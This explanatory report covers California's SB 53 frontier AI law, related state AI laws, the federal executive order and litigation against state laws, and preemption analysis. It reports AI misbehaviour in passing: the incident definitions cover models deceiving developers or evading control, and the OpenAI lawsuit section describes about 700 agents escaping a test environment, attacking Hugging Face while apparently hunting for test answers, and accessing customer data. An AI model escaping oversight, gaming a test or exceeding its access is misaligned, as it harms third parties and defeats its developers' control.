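# California's SB 53 and other AI laws under federal challenge

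## What do SB 53 and California's other AI laws require?

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety documents and report serious incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). Three weeks before that date, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force and challenge state AI laws in court.

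Much of the dispute concerns preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it or enters a field it reserves. A president's objection alone cannot override a state law, because preemption requires federal law, such as a statute or an agency regulation issued under one.

### Who and what SB 53 covers

Coverage depends on computing power and revenue. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations (basic calculations by a computer chip). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or has begun training one that it intends to take past the threshold. It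 is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the legislature defined narrowly. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things in that incident:

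- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity and information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

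Developers must report critical safety incidents, and most kinds require actual harm. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Any harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts. The only kind that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A model could therefore escape its test environment and operate on the internet for days without creating a reportable incident, as long as it hurt nobody and did not deceive its developer.

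### The duties

SB 53's heaviest duty is for large frontier developers, which must each write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The framework has to explain how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also cover the company's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A large developer violates the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, though SB 53 sets no danger threshold of its own and forbids no model. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

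Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report needs only the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions, along with the company's website and a way to contact the company. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card, the technical document that AI companies commonly publish with a new model, counts as the report if it contains the same information.

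Large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, because companies often use their newest models in-house before releasing them to the public. The summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule in writing.

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports. The incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records requests, but from January 1, 2027 the office must produce an anonymized yearly report on incidents.

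SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

The whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not prevent these employees from making disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate, or retaliate against them for doing so. The rules do not cover disclosures to the press. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety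 from a catastrophic risk. If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

### Penalties, redactions and federal rules

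Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties, and only from large frontier developers. The penalties are up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and apply when a developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident, or breaches its own framework.

Developers may redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. They must describe what kind of material they redacted and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years.

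SB 53 also lets developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard in place of California's if the Office of Emergency Services designates one. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, even if it doesn't require any report to California. Once a developer declares that it will follow the federal standard, meeting that standard counts as complying with California's reporting rules, and failing to meet it violates SB 53. The requirements for a framework and transparency reports would still apply. Separately, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, and if a court strikes down one provision, the rest stays in force.

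### A worked example

Suppose a developer uses 6×10^25 operations to train a model and another 5×10^25 to fine-tune it. The total is 1.1×10^26, so the model is a frontier model, although neither stage alone would have made it one. If the developer planned the fine-tuning from the start, it became a frontier developer when training began. Its legal obligations then depend on its revenue.

| Duty | At $400 million a year | At $600 million a year |
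|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | No | Yes |
| Transparency report | Basic facts | Basic facts and risk summaries |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Critical safety incident reports | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on false statements | On catastrophic risk | Also on following its framework |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous channel |
| Civil penalties under SB 53 | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

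The test is based on the preceding calendar year, so a company that first passes $500 million in 2026 takes on the extra duties in 2027. The developer in the last row, at $400 million, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, yet SB 53 contains no fine for failing to do so.

### How far the 10^26 threshold reaches

The threshold now looks high for some of the models it was meant to cover. Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Many used "considerably less", according to a passage quoted by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

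Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after the initial training, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified, as backslashN reported. That appears to match how SB 53 counts, but the two methods may differ on models that build on earlier ones. If a base model took 8×10^25 operations and a later release added 4×10^25 of further training, SB 53 would count both, and the total of 1.2×10^26 would make the release a frontier model. A company that counted only the new work would report 4×10^25. McCandlish's clarification, as backslashN relayed it, does not show which method Anthropic used, so Kaplan's statement does not prove that every model below Anthropic's figure is also below California's.

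If the two counts do agree, "most" still leaves room for some Claude models above the line, and a single one is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. Anthropic would then still face the whistleblower rules, which also cover risks from a frontier developer's smaller general-purpose models, and with revenue far above $500 million it would still need a framework. But the duties to publish a transparency report and to report incidents apply only to frontier models, so Anthropic could choose whether to do either for a Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable the model. A rival that never trained a model above the threshold would have no obligations under SB 53.

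The legislature expected the definition to become outdated. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update it, taking into account how easily outsiders can verify that a model is covered. Such verification is difficult. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too high. The department can only make recommendations, so changing the definition would require a new law.

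### Other California AI laws

AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to many more companies than SB 53 because it has no threshold for computing power or revenue. It requires developers of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, to post a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. They must do this for systems released since January 1, 2022, and again with each new release or substantial modification. The AI company xAI has sued to block the law.

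SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, requires large providers to embed a hidden, machine-readable disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems generate, as far as technically feasible. If a provider finds that a licensee has altered its system to remove this capability, it must revoke the license within 96 hours. Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* puts the penalty at $5,000 per violation. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed the act's start from January 1 to August 2, 2026, and the law covers hosting platforms from January 1, 2027. On September 30, 2026, Newsom signed another bill to strengthen the act, along with a ban on deleting digital watermarks, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

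SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which offer users a continuing, humanlike relationship. Its basic rule is that operators must tell users they are dealing with an AI, according to O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025). Operators must also disclose their safety protocols and report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. People harmed by a violation can sue for damages or a court order (DLA Piper, 2025). Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots the same day he signed SB 243, fearing that it might amount to a ban, and promised to work on the subject again in 2026.

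The result was SB 1119, which OpenAI supported and Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. It limits how long minors can spend with a chatbot and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026). Operators must also undergo independent child safety audits, and a child who suffers actual harm can sue. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) found that all the other AI and privacy bills from that session leave enforcement to state agencies or the Attorney General. One of them, SB 947, signed on September 30, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. Under California's usual rule, laws from the 2026 session take effect on January 1, 2027 unless they set another date.

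California enacted two more laws in September 2026 to prepare for outside audits. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets standards for AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must open a registry by January 1, 2029, and that from that date only registered auditors may carry out audits needed for compliance with state law. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require an audit. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Illinois went further with a July 2026 law requiring annual independent audits of major frontier developers.

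### The lawsuit against OpenAI

California relied on older law when it sued OpenAI over the safety of its models. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, over a July intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. Bonta put the number of agents at about 700, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and said they had accessed five customer datasets.

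California Attorney General Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it had them under control, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

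The caption of the complaint lists two legal grounds, California's Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance provisions of its Civil Code. SB 53 is not one of them, and the introduction does not mention it. SB 53 could still play a role, because the Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" business practices, which a plaintiff can establish by proving a breach of another statute. But Bonta is seeking the Unfair Competition Law's penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, whereas SB 53 would allow up to $1 million.

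The text of SB 53 suggests some reasons for the choice. Its penalty section provides only for fines, while Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from them. It is also unclear whether the intrusion was a critical safety incident. No death, injury or billion-dollar loss has come to light, so the state would have to rely on the deception clause and show that the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. A claim that OpenAI broke its own published framework might be easier to prove. Bonta alleges that the company failed to follow its "internal policies", but the introduction does not connect them to the framework that SB 53 requires.

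OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that since the intrusion OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so. In the complaint, however, Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling and of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

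## What has the Trump administration done about California's AI laws, and how has California answered?

The Trump administration has threatened states over their AI laws with lawsuits, loss of funding and federal preemption. The Justice Department has opposed laws in Colorado and Minnesota, but as of early December 2026 no federal lawsuit against a California AI law was publicly known. California's leaders have promised to fight any such suit and have continued to pass AI laws.

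### The December 2025 order

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an order giving instructions to federal agencies. He begins the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), by objecting that 50 different state regimes make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, that states increasingly require companies to embed "ideological bias" in their models, and that some state laws reach beyond state borders. The only law he names is Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he says may force models to produce false results.

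Trump gave the US Attorney General 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The agencies that received his other instructions have moved much more slowly than the Justice Department.

The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and say which of them the task force should consider. The list must at least include laws that require models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose or report information in a way that violates the Constitution. Officials could try to put SB 53 and AB 2013 in the second category, since both consist largely of disclosure requirements.

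AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* (2026) says the Commerce Department's list came out on March 11 and included SB 53. That appears to be an error. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, wrote on April 29 that the Commerce Department had yet to release a list. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, wrote the same on June 22 in a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF).

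**Broadband money and other grants.** The order tells the Commerce Department to bar states with listed laws, as far as federal law allows, from receiving "non-deployment" funds under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program, which pays for expanding internet access. These funds go to purposes other than building networks. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) put them at about $21 billion nationally and reported in March that the department had postponed its guidance. Members of Congress complained in a June 11 letter that states still lacked the guidance (Office of Rep. McClain Delaney, 2026).

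Other federal agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants. A state with a conflicting AI law could then receive a grant only if it signed a binding agreement not to enforce that law while the grant lasts. If California accepted such terms for SB 53, the administration could pause the law's enforcement without having to win in court.

**The FCC.** The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, must consider adopting a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that preempts conflicting state laws. Of the order's instructions to agencies, this one is the closest to SB 53, which also requires reporting and disclosure. But the FCC's 90-day deadline doesn't start running until the Commerce list is published, which is why Jung's WLF commentary described the commission as "in limbo".

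The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. It missed the March deadline and released a proposed policy statement on July 1, open for comment until the end of the month. The FTC (2026) argues that a company may deceive its customers if it distorts a model's answers to serve an undisclosed ideological goal, and that federal law preempts state laws that conflict with this rule. Its example is again Colorado's law, and PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the proposal targets the revised version as well. The theory fits SB 53 poorly because SB 53 does not tell companies what their models should output.

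**Legislation.** In the order, Trump also told two of his advisers to draft a proposal for a federal law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws, and the White House released its framework in March 2026. The order bars the proposal from preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, on computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), and on state governments' purchase and use of AI.

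KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* (2025) reports that those exemptions left State Senator Josh Becker unsure whether the order affected California's companion chatbot law, which he co-authored, because only parts of it concern children. The exemptions limit only what the advisers may propose to Congress, so the task force can still sue over a child safety law.

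### Criticism of California and of states in general

The administration's main documents on state AI laws mention neither California nor SB 53: the order, the memo that created the task force, the FTC's announcement, and the Justice Department's statement on its Colorado case. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI and crypto adviser when Trump signed the order, was a leading advocate of blocking state AI rules. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, he was talking about Colorado when he said AI models should not have to "alter truthful output to comply with DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

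The complaint about ideological bias has little to do with SB 53, which is about catastrophic risk. The complaints that state laws create a patchwork of rules and reach beyond state borders fit SB 53 better. Many leading AI developers are based in California but sell their models nationwide, and the safety framework a company writes to comply with SB 53 describes how it handles its models everywhere.

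California officials assumed from the start that the order was aimed at their state. State Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, had already said he thought the task force could target the law, according to GovTech's *Lawmakers Threaten Legal Fight Over AI Executive Order*. On the day Trump signed the order, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* listed the kinds of California law it said were under threat. The list included laws that guide the development of frontier models and guard against catastrophic harm, a description that fits SB 53.

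### California's replies

Newsom answered the charge that state rules hold back innovation with figures on the size of California's AI industry. The state is home to 33 of the world's top 50 privately held AI companies, his office said. In the year to mid-2025, Bay Area companies raised 51% of the money that US AI start-ups raised on Carta, a platform that tracks company ownership. California had passed 42 AI laws in a decade, more than any other state, according to Stanford figures cited by KQED. The industry therefore grew in a state with many AI laws, but these figures can't measure SB 53's effect on innovation because they all date from before it took effect.

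On the patchwork of state laws, California's legislators mostly said they would welcome a strong federal law. Hours before the signing, Wiener and 19 colleagues wrote to their counterparts in Congress, opposing preemption and offering to help write federal AI legislation. *California State Senator Becker 'Slams' President Trump's Executive Order* (2025), from State Senator Josh Becker's office, went further and called California's rules "international models that the federal government should adopt rather than attack". Newsom was less hopeful. He said the administration and Republicans in Congress had proved unable to pass even basic consumer protections for AI, so giving them sole control would mean no safeguards.

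State Senator Jerry McNerney conceded part of the administration's point, telling the Sacramento Bee in an article carried by GovTech that he understood why separate state rules would burden companies. He compared them to the existing patchwork of state rules on emissions and privacy. He also said the order would not discourage legislators from proposing narrowly tailored bills.

Wiener answered the claim that states were exceeding their powers by saying that they have set product safety rules for decades. He promised to see the administration in court if it tried to enforce the order. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan called the order "legally dubious and morally indefensible". State Attorney General Rob Bonta, who would have to bring or defend any such case, was more cautious. He told reporters the day after the signing that it was too early to decide on legal action, because his office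 doesn't sue until there is something it can act on. His office had already sued the administration 49 times that year.

Newsom also said that Trump and Sacks were "running a con" to enrich themselves and their associates. His statement gave no details to support the accusation.

Some Republicans also objected to the administration's approach. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis had criticized the idea of Congress blocking state rules without a coherent replacement, and went ahead with a state AI bill of rights covering parental controls, privacy and data centers. Utah Governor Spencer Cox called for an alternative that would protect both children and American competitiveness. According to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order*, the order reflected neither man's ideas. Both governors were defending their own states' right to regulate, not endorsing SB 53.

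In spring 2026 Newsom responded with his own executive order on the AI that California's government buys. The state will write contracting standards that require companies to explain their policies on illegal content, model bias, and violations of civil rights and free speech. The order also lets California separate its approval of suppliers from the federal government's if necessary. In *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules*, Axios interpreted this provision as a response to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Several policy experts told Axios that the order might lack strong legal force but would still influence companies that want the state's business.

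Newsom's choice of subject was shrewd, because Trump had told his advisers to leave state purchasing, among other topics, out of their preemption proposal. A White House official responded only that the administration was "proud" of its own legislative framework and "happy to engage" with bills consistent with it.

California has also kept enforcing its laws against AI companies. Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, eleven months after the order, and announced the suit in the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

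### The AI Litigation Task Force

The US Attorney General created the task force on January 9, 2026, within the 30-day deadline. The Justice Department's memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), makes the Attorney General or a designee the chair and the Associate Attorney General the vice chair. The other members come from the offices of the Deputy Attorney General, the Associate Attorney General and the Solicitor General, and from the Civil Division. The Attorney General can add others.

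The memo repeats the order's legal grounds. The task force is to argue that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt them, or that they are "otherwise unlawful". It must also consult four White House advisers, including the adviser for AI and crypto, about which laws to challenge. The memo does not name any state laws.

#### Colorado

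The Justice Department first went to court against a state AI law on April 24, 2026, in Colorado. The law required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a mortgage, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Elon Musk's xAI had sued on April 9 to block the law before it took effect on June 30. The company argued that the law was too vague and violated the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause and the Equal Protection Clause.

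The department moved to join the suit on equal protection grounds alone. The Justice Department (2026) objected that the law made companies responsible for unintentional differences in how their systems affect people of different races or sexes. It argued that companies would have to discriminate on purpose to avoid liability. It also argued that the law permitted intentional discrimination by exempting systems that aim to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

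The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government join a private suit that alleges a denial of equal protection on grounds such as race or sex, if the Attorney General certifies that the case is of general public importance. The department probably intervened on this basis, which would explain why it did not take up xAI's other arguments. It could not use the same provision against SB 53, because that law draws no distinctions by race or sex.

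Colorado backed down quickly. According to Cooper and colleagues, the state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until a judge had ruled on the company's planned request for a preliminary injunction. The court approved the pause on April 27. The legislature then replaced the law with a narrower one based on notifying consumers, and the governor signed it. Gibson (2026), in *xAI v. Weiser*, still listed the case as ongoing on June 1. The law firm McDermott, in *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, expected both xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law too. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that the administration's criticism in July still centered on the repealed law.

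The department's statement did not mention the task force, and the department didn't answer when Axios asked whether the Colorado case was part of the task force's work. Jung's WLF commentary nevertheless counted Colorado as the task force's first win. The law was paused without a ruling that it was unconstitutional. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reported that Colorado's governor had wanted to change the law since he signed it in 2024 and had released a plan to do so in March, before xAI sued. The administration was pushing against a law that Colorado's own leaders disliked, whereas SB 53 has the support of California's governor and the bill's author, who both appear to want to defend it.

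#### Minnesota

The department supported xAI less directly in Minnesota, which had banned AI tools that "nudify" or sexually alter images of people. On August 18, 2026, the department filed a statement of interest, which lets it give its views without joining a case. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, whose office makes him the task force's vice chair, signed the statement. According to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*, the department took no position on whether the judge should block the law. It argued that the ban went further than federal laws on the same subject, for example by covering adults who alter images of themselves, and warned that heavy state regulation could harm the AI industry.

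The judge refused to block the law on September 4. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes his finding that the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State". The judge also held xAI's delay against the company, which had waited nearly three months after the law's enactment to sue. A company that asked for a preliminary injunction against SB 53 now, eleven months after it took effect, would face the same objection.

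The case also shows that the order's child safety exemption does little to restrain the department in court. Minnesota's attorney general defends the ban partly as a protection against child sexual abuse material. The department said it shared the aim of fighting abusive images but still filed against the state's approach.

#### California

The department has had an obvious opportunity to do the same in California, where xAI sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013, the training data law. After a trial judge refused a preliminary injunction, xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The case has drawn outside briefs. In one from July 2026, the Knight Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, argued that the public needs more transparency about AI systems (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). As of early December, no federal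 brief in the appeal had come to light.

A suit against SB 53 would also be harder to bring than the Colorado case. Jung pointed out that in Colorado the department relied on a private company to sue first, and that it would face greater challenges in bringing its own cases. No AI company is known to have sued over SB 53, so the department would probably have to start the case itself.

### The task force on AI misuse and the September 2026 accord

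In November 2026 the Justice Department created another AI task force. Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that it will coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. It will also be the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) The earlier AI Litigation Task Force exists only to challenge state laws.

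The White House has also sought voluntary promises from AI companies. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with companies in the industry. Reuters reported in December that six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The commitment to outside audits goes further than SB 53, which does not require them.

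The accord suggests that the administration now sees some value in the kind of precautions that California regulates. But voluntary commitments to the White House cannot preempt state laws such as SB 53, so companies that keep them must still comply with those laws. The accord also doesn't revoke the December 2025 order, which still directs the task force to sue.

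## Can federal preemption or the Commerce Clause override SB 53?

Federal law as it stands in December 2026 probably does not override SB 53. No federal statute sets rules on catastrophic AI risk that SB 53 could contradict, and in 2023 the Supreme Court weakened the main Commerce Clause argument. Congress could override SB 53 with a new law, and three proposals from 2026 would do so.

### Preemption under existing federal law

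Courts recognize three forms of preemption. Express preemption applies when Congress passes a statute that explicitly bars states from regulating a subject. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when a state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Field preemption applies when Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that states cannot add their own rules, even ones that agree with federal law. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court found that Congress had occupied the field of registering foreign nationals.

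A federal court has already held that federal law preempts one of California's AI laws. AB 2655, signed in September 2024, required certain online platforms to remove "materially deceptive content" about candidates and election officials, including deepfakes. X Corp. and the video platform Rumble sued under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability for what their users post and bars liability under inconsistent state laws. AB 2655 plainly conflicted with Section 230 because it penalized platforms for leaving users' posts up. In the *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled for both companies. According to Courthouse News, he said from the bench that "the whole statute is preempted", but his injunction protects only X Corp.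 and Rumble. He did not rule on their free speech claims.

A federal judge blocked part of SB 1144, a California law on online marketplaces, because a 2022 federal law on the same subject contains an explicit preemption clause (Daily Journal's *Federal judge blocks California law targeting online marketplaces*).

SB 53's opponents have no such statute to cite. Section 230 protects companies from liability for other people's content, whereas SB 53 covers a developer's own safety documents and incidents involving its own models. No federal law forbids a company to publish a safety framework, so a developer can comply with both state and federal law. The Justice Department could argue that SB 53 obstructs a national policy of light regulation, but that policy comes from the December 2025 order, not from Congress. Senator Ted Cruz tried to pass a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate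 rejected it 99–1, as Jung noted in his WLF commentary.

#### Could the FCC or FTC fill the gap?

A federal agency can preempt state law with a binding rule, but only within the powers Congress has given it. The Supreme Court applied that limit to the FCC in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986).

The FCC regulates communication by wire and radio. AI companies deliver their products over the internet, but training a model and assessing its risks are not communication services. The FCC might invoke Section 253 of the Communications Act, which lets it override state rules that prevent companies from providing telecommunications, but SB 53 does not prevent any company from doing so.

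Courts have already rejected a similar attempt at preemption. After the FCC gave up most of its authority over broadband, it tried to stop states from adopting net neutrality rules, which require internet providers to treat all traffic equally. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in 2019 that the commission could not impose a blanket ban on state rules in an area it said it had no power to regulate. The Ninth Circuit, which would hear an appeal over SB 53, upheld California's net neutrality law in 2022 for similar reasons.

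The FTC has a better claim to authority over AI companies, because Congress empowered it to stop unfair and deceptive practices in most industries. But the policy statement it proposed in July 2026 would only explain its view of the law and would not bind the courts. The FTC could use a slower procedure to write a binding rule, which could require disclosures. That rule would displace only state laws that conflicted with it, and SB 53 itself forbids false statements about catastrophic risk. The FTC has no general power to stop states from requiring more disclosure than it does.

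### The dormant Commerce Clause

The dormant Commerce Clause does not depend on a federal statute. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, relies on it to argue that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses, such as fraud, within their borders. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) set out the firm's case four weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that companies develop models for the whole country, so one state's rules on development control development in the others. They say the costs outweigh the local benefits, especially for start-ups, which can't easily keep a product out of one state or pass the costs on to customers. In their view, Congress's failure to act does not entitle states to fill the gap.

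The Commerce Clause restricts laws most strictly when they favor a state's own businesses over outsiders. Challengers can't use that rule against SB 53, because it applies the same thresholds wherever a developer is based. Much of the burden also falls on California's own companies. Perault and Ramaswamy accept that few recent AI proposals explicitly discriminate against out-of-state businesses.

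#### Control of conduct in other states

Perault and Ramaswamy put more weight on older Supreme Court statements that a state may not regulate commerce wholly outside its borders. Pork producers made the same argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, although nearly all the pork its residents ate came from other states. All nine justices rejected the theory that a law is almost automatically invalid because it changes how people do business elsewhere. The majority said the older cases concerned price rules that discriminated against out-of-state commerce.

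The Commerce Clause argument against state laws that regulate business outside the state still has some force. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against a Minnesota law that controlled drug prices in sales between companies outside the state. Perault and Ramaswamy cite the decision as evidence that courts still enforce a geographic limit on state laws.

SB 53 is more exposed to this argument than the pork law was, because the pork law regulated sales in California, while SB 53's definition of a frontier developer has no geographic limit. Perault and Ramaswamy criticized another California bill, AB 1018, for the same omission, giving the example of a Washington State company that trains its model there and never does business in California. SB 53 would be vulnerable if California enforced it against such a company. A court could avoid the problem by reading the law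 narrowly, since California courts presume that state statutes do not govern conduct elsewhere unless the legislature clearly says so. Such a case is also unlikely, because the leading developers all sell to Californians.

Legal scholars had answered much of the broader argument before the current dispute. Jack Goldsmith and Alan Sykes argued in *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause* (2001) that state laws routinely affect people elsewhere and that these effects alone do not make the laws unconstitutional. In *State Regulation of Online Behavior* (2023), Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh defended state rules that online companies can apply only to local users by detecting users' locations. Their reasoning fits chatbot rules better than it fits SB 53, because a company can block or change its chatbot in California, but its safety framework covers its models everywhere.

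#### Burden on interstate commerce

A law that neither discriminates nor controls outside conduct can still fail the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a court strikes down a law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The pork producers estimated their costs at $290 million to $348 million and still lost. A majority found the burden insufficient, partly because farmers could change all their operations, set some aside for California, or stop selling there, a point Perault and Ramaswamy stress.

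The *Pike* test survived the case. By Perault and Ramaswamy's count, six justices wanted to keep it and three would have abandoned it. Chief Justice John Roberts and three colleagues dissented and would have sent the case back for a lower court to consider whether the pork law's burden outweighed its benefits. Perault and Ramaswamy overstate the dissent when they write that these four would have invalidated the law, but the four were still open to a challenge based on heavy nationwide costs.

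SB 53 seems unlikely to impose costs on that scale. Farmers had to rebuild barns or keep fewer pigs, whereas AI developers must write documents, report incidents and follow their own plans. Perault and Ramaswamy's concern for start-ups is also weaker here, since the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Their best remaining argument is that leaving California might not free a company from the law, because the law's duties don't depend on sales there.

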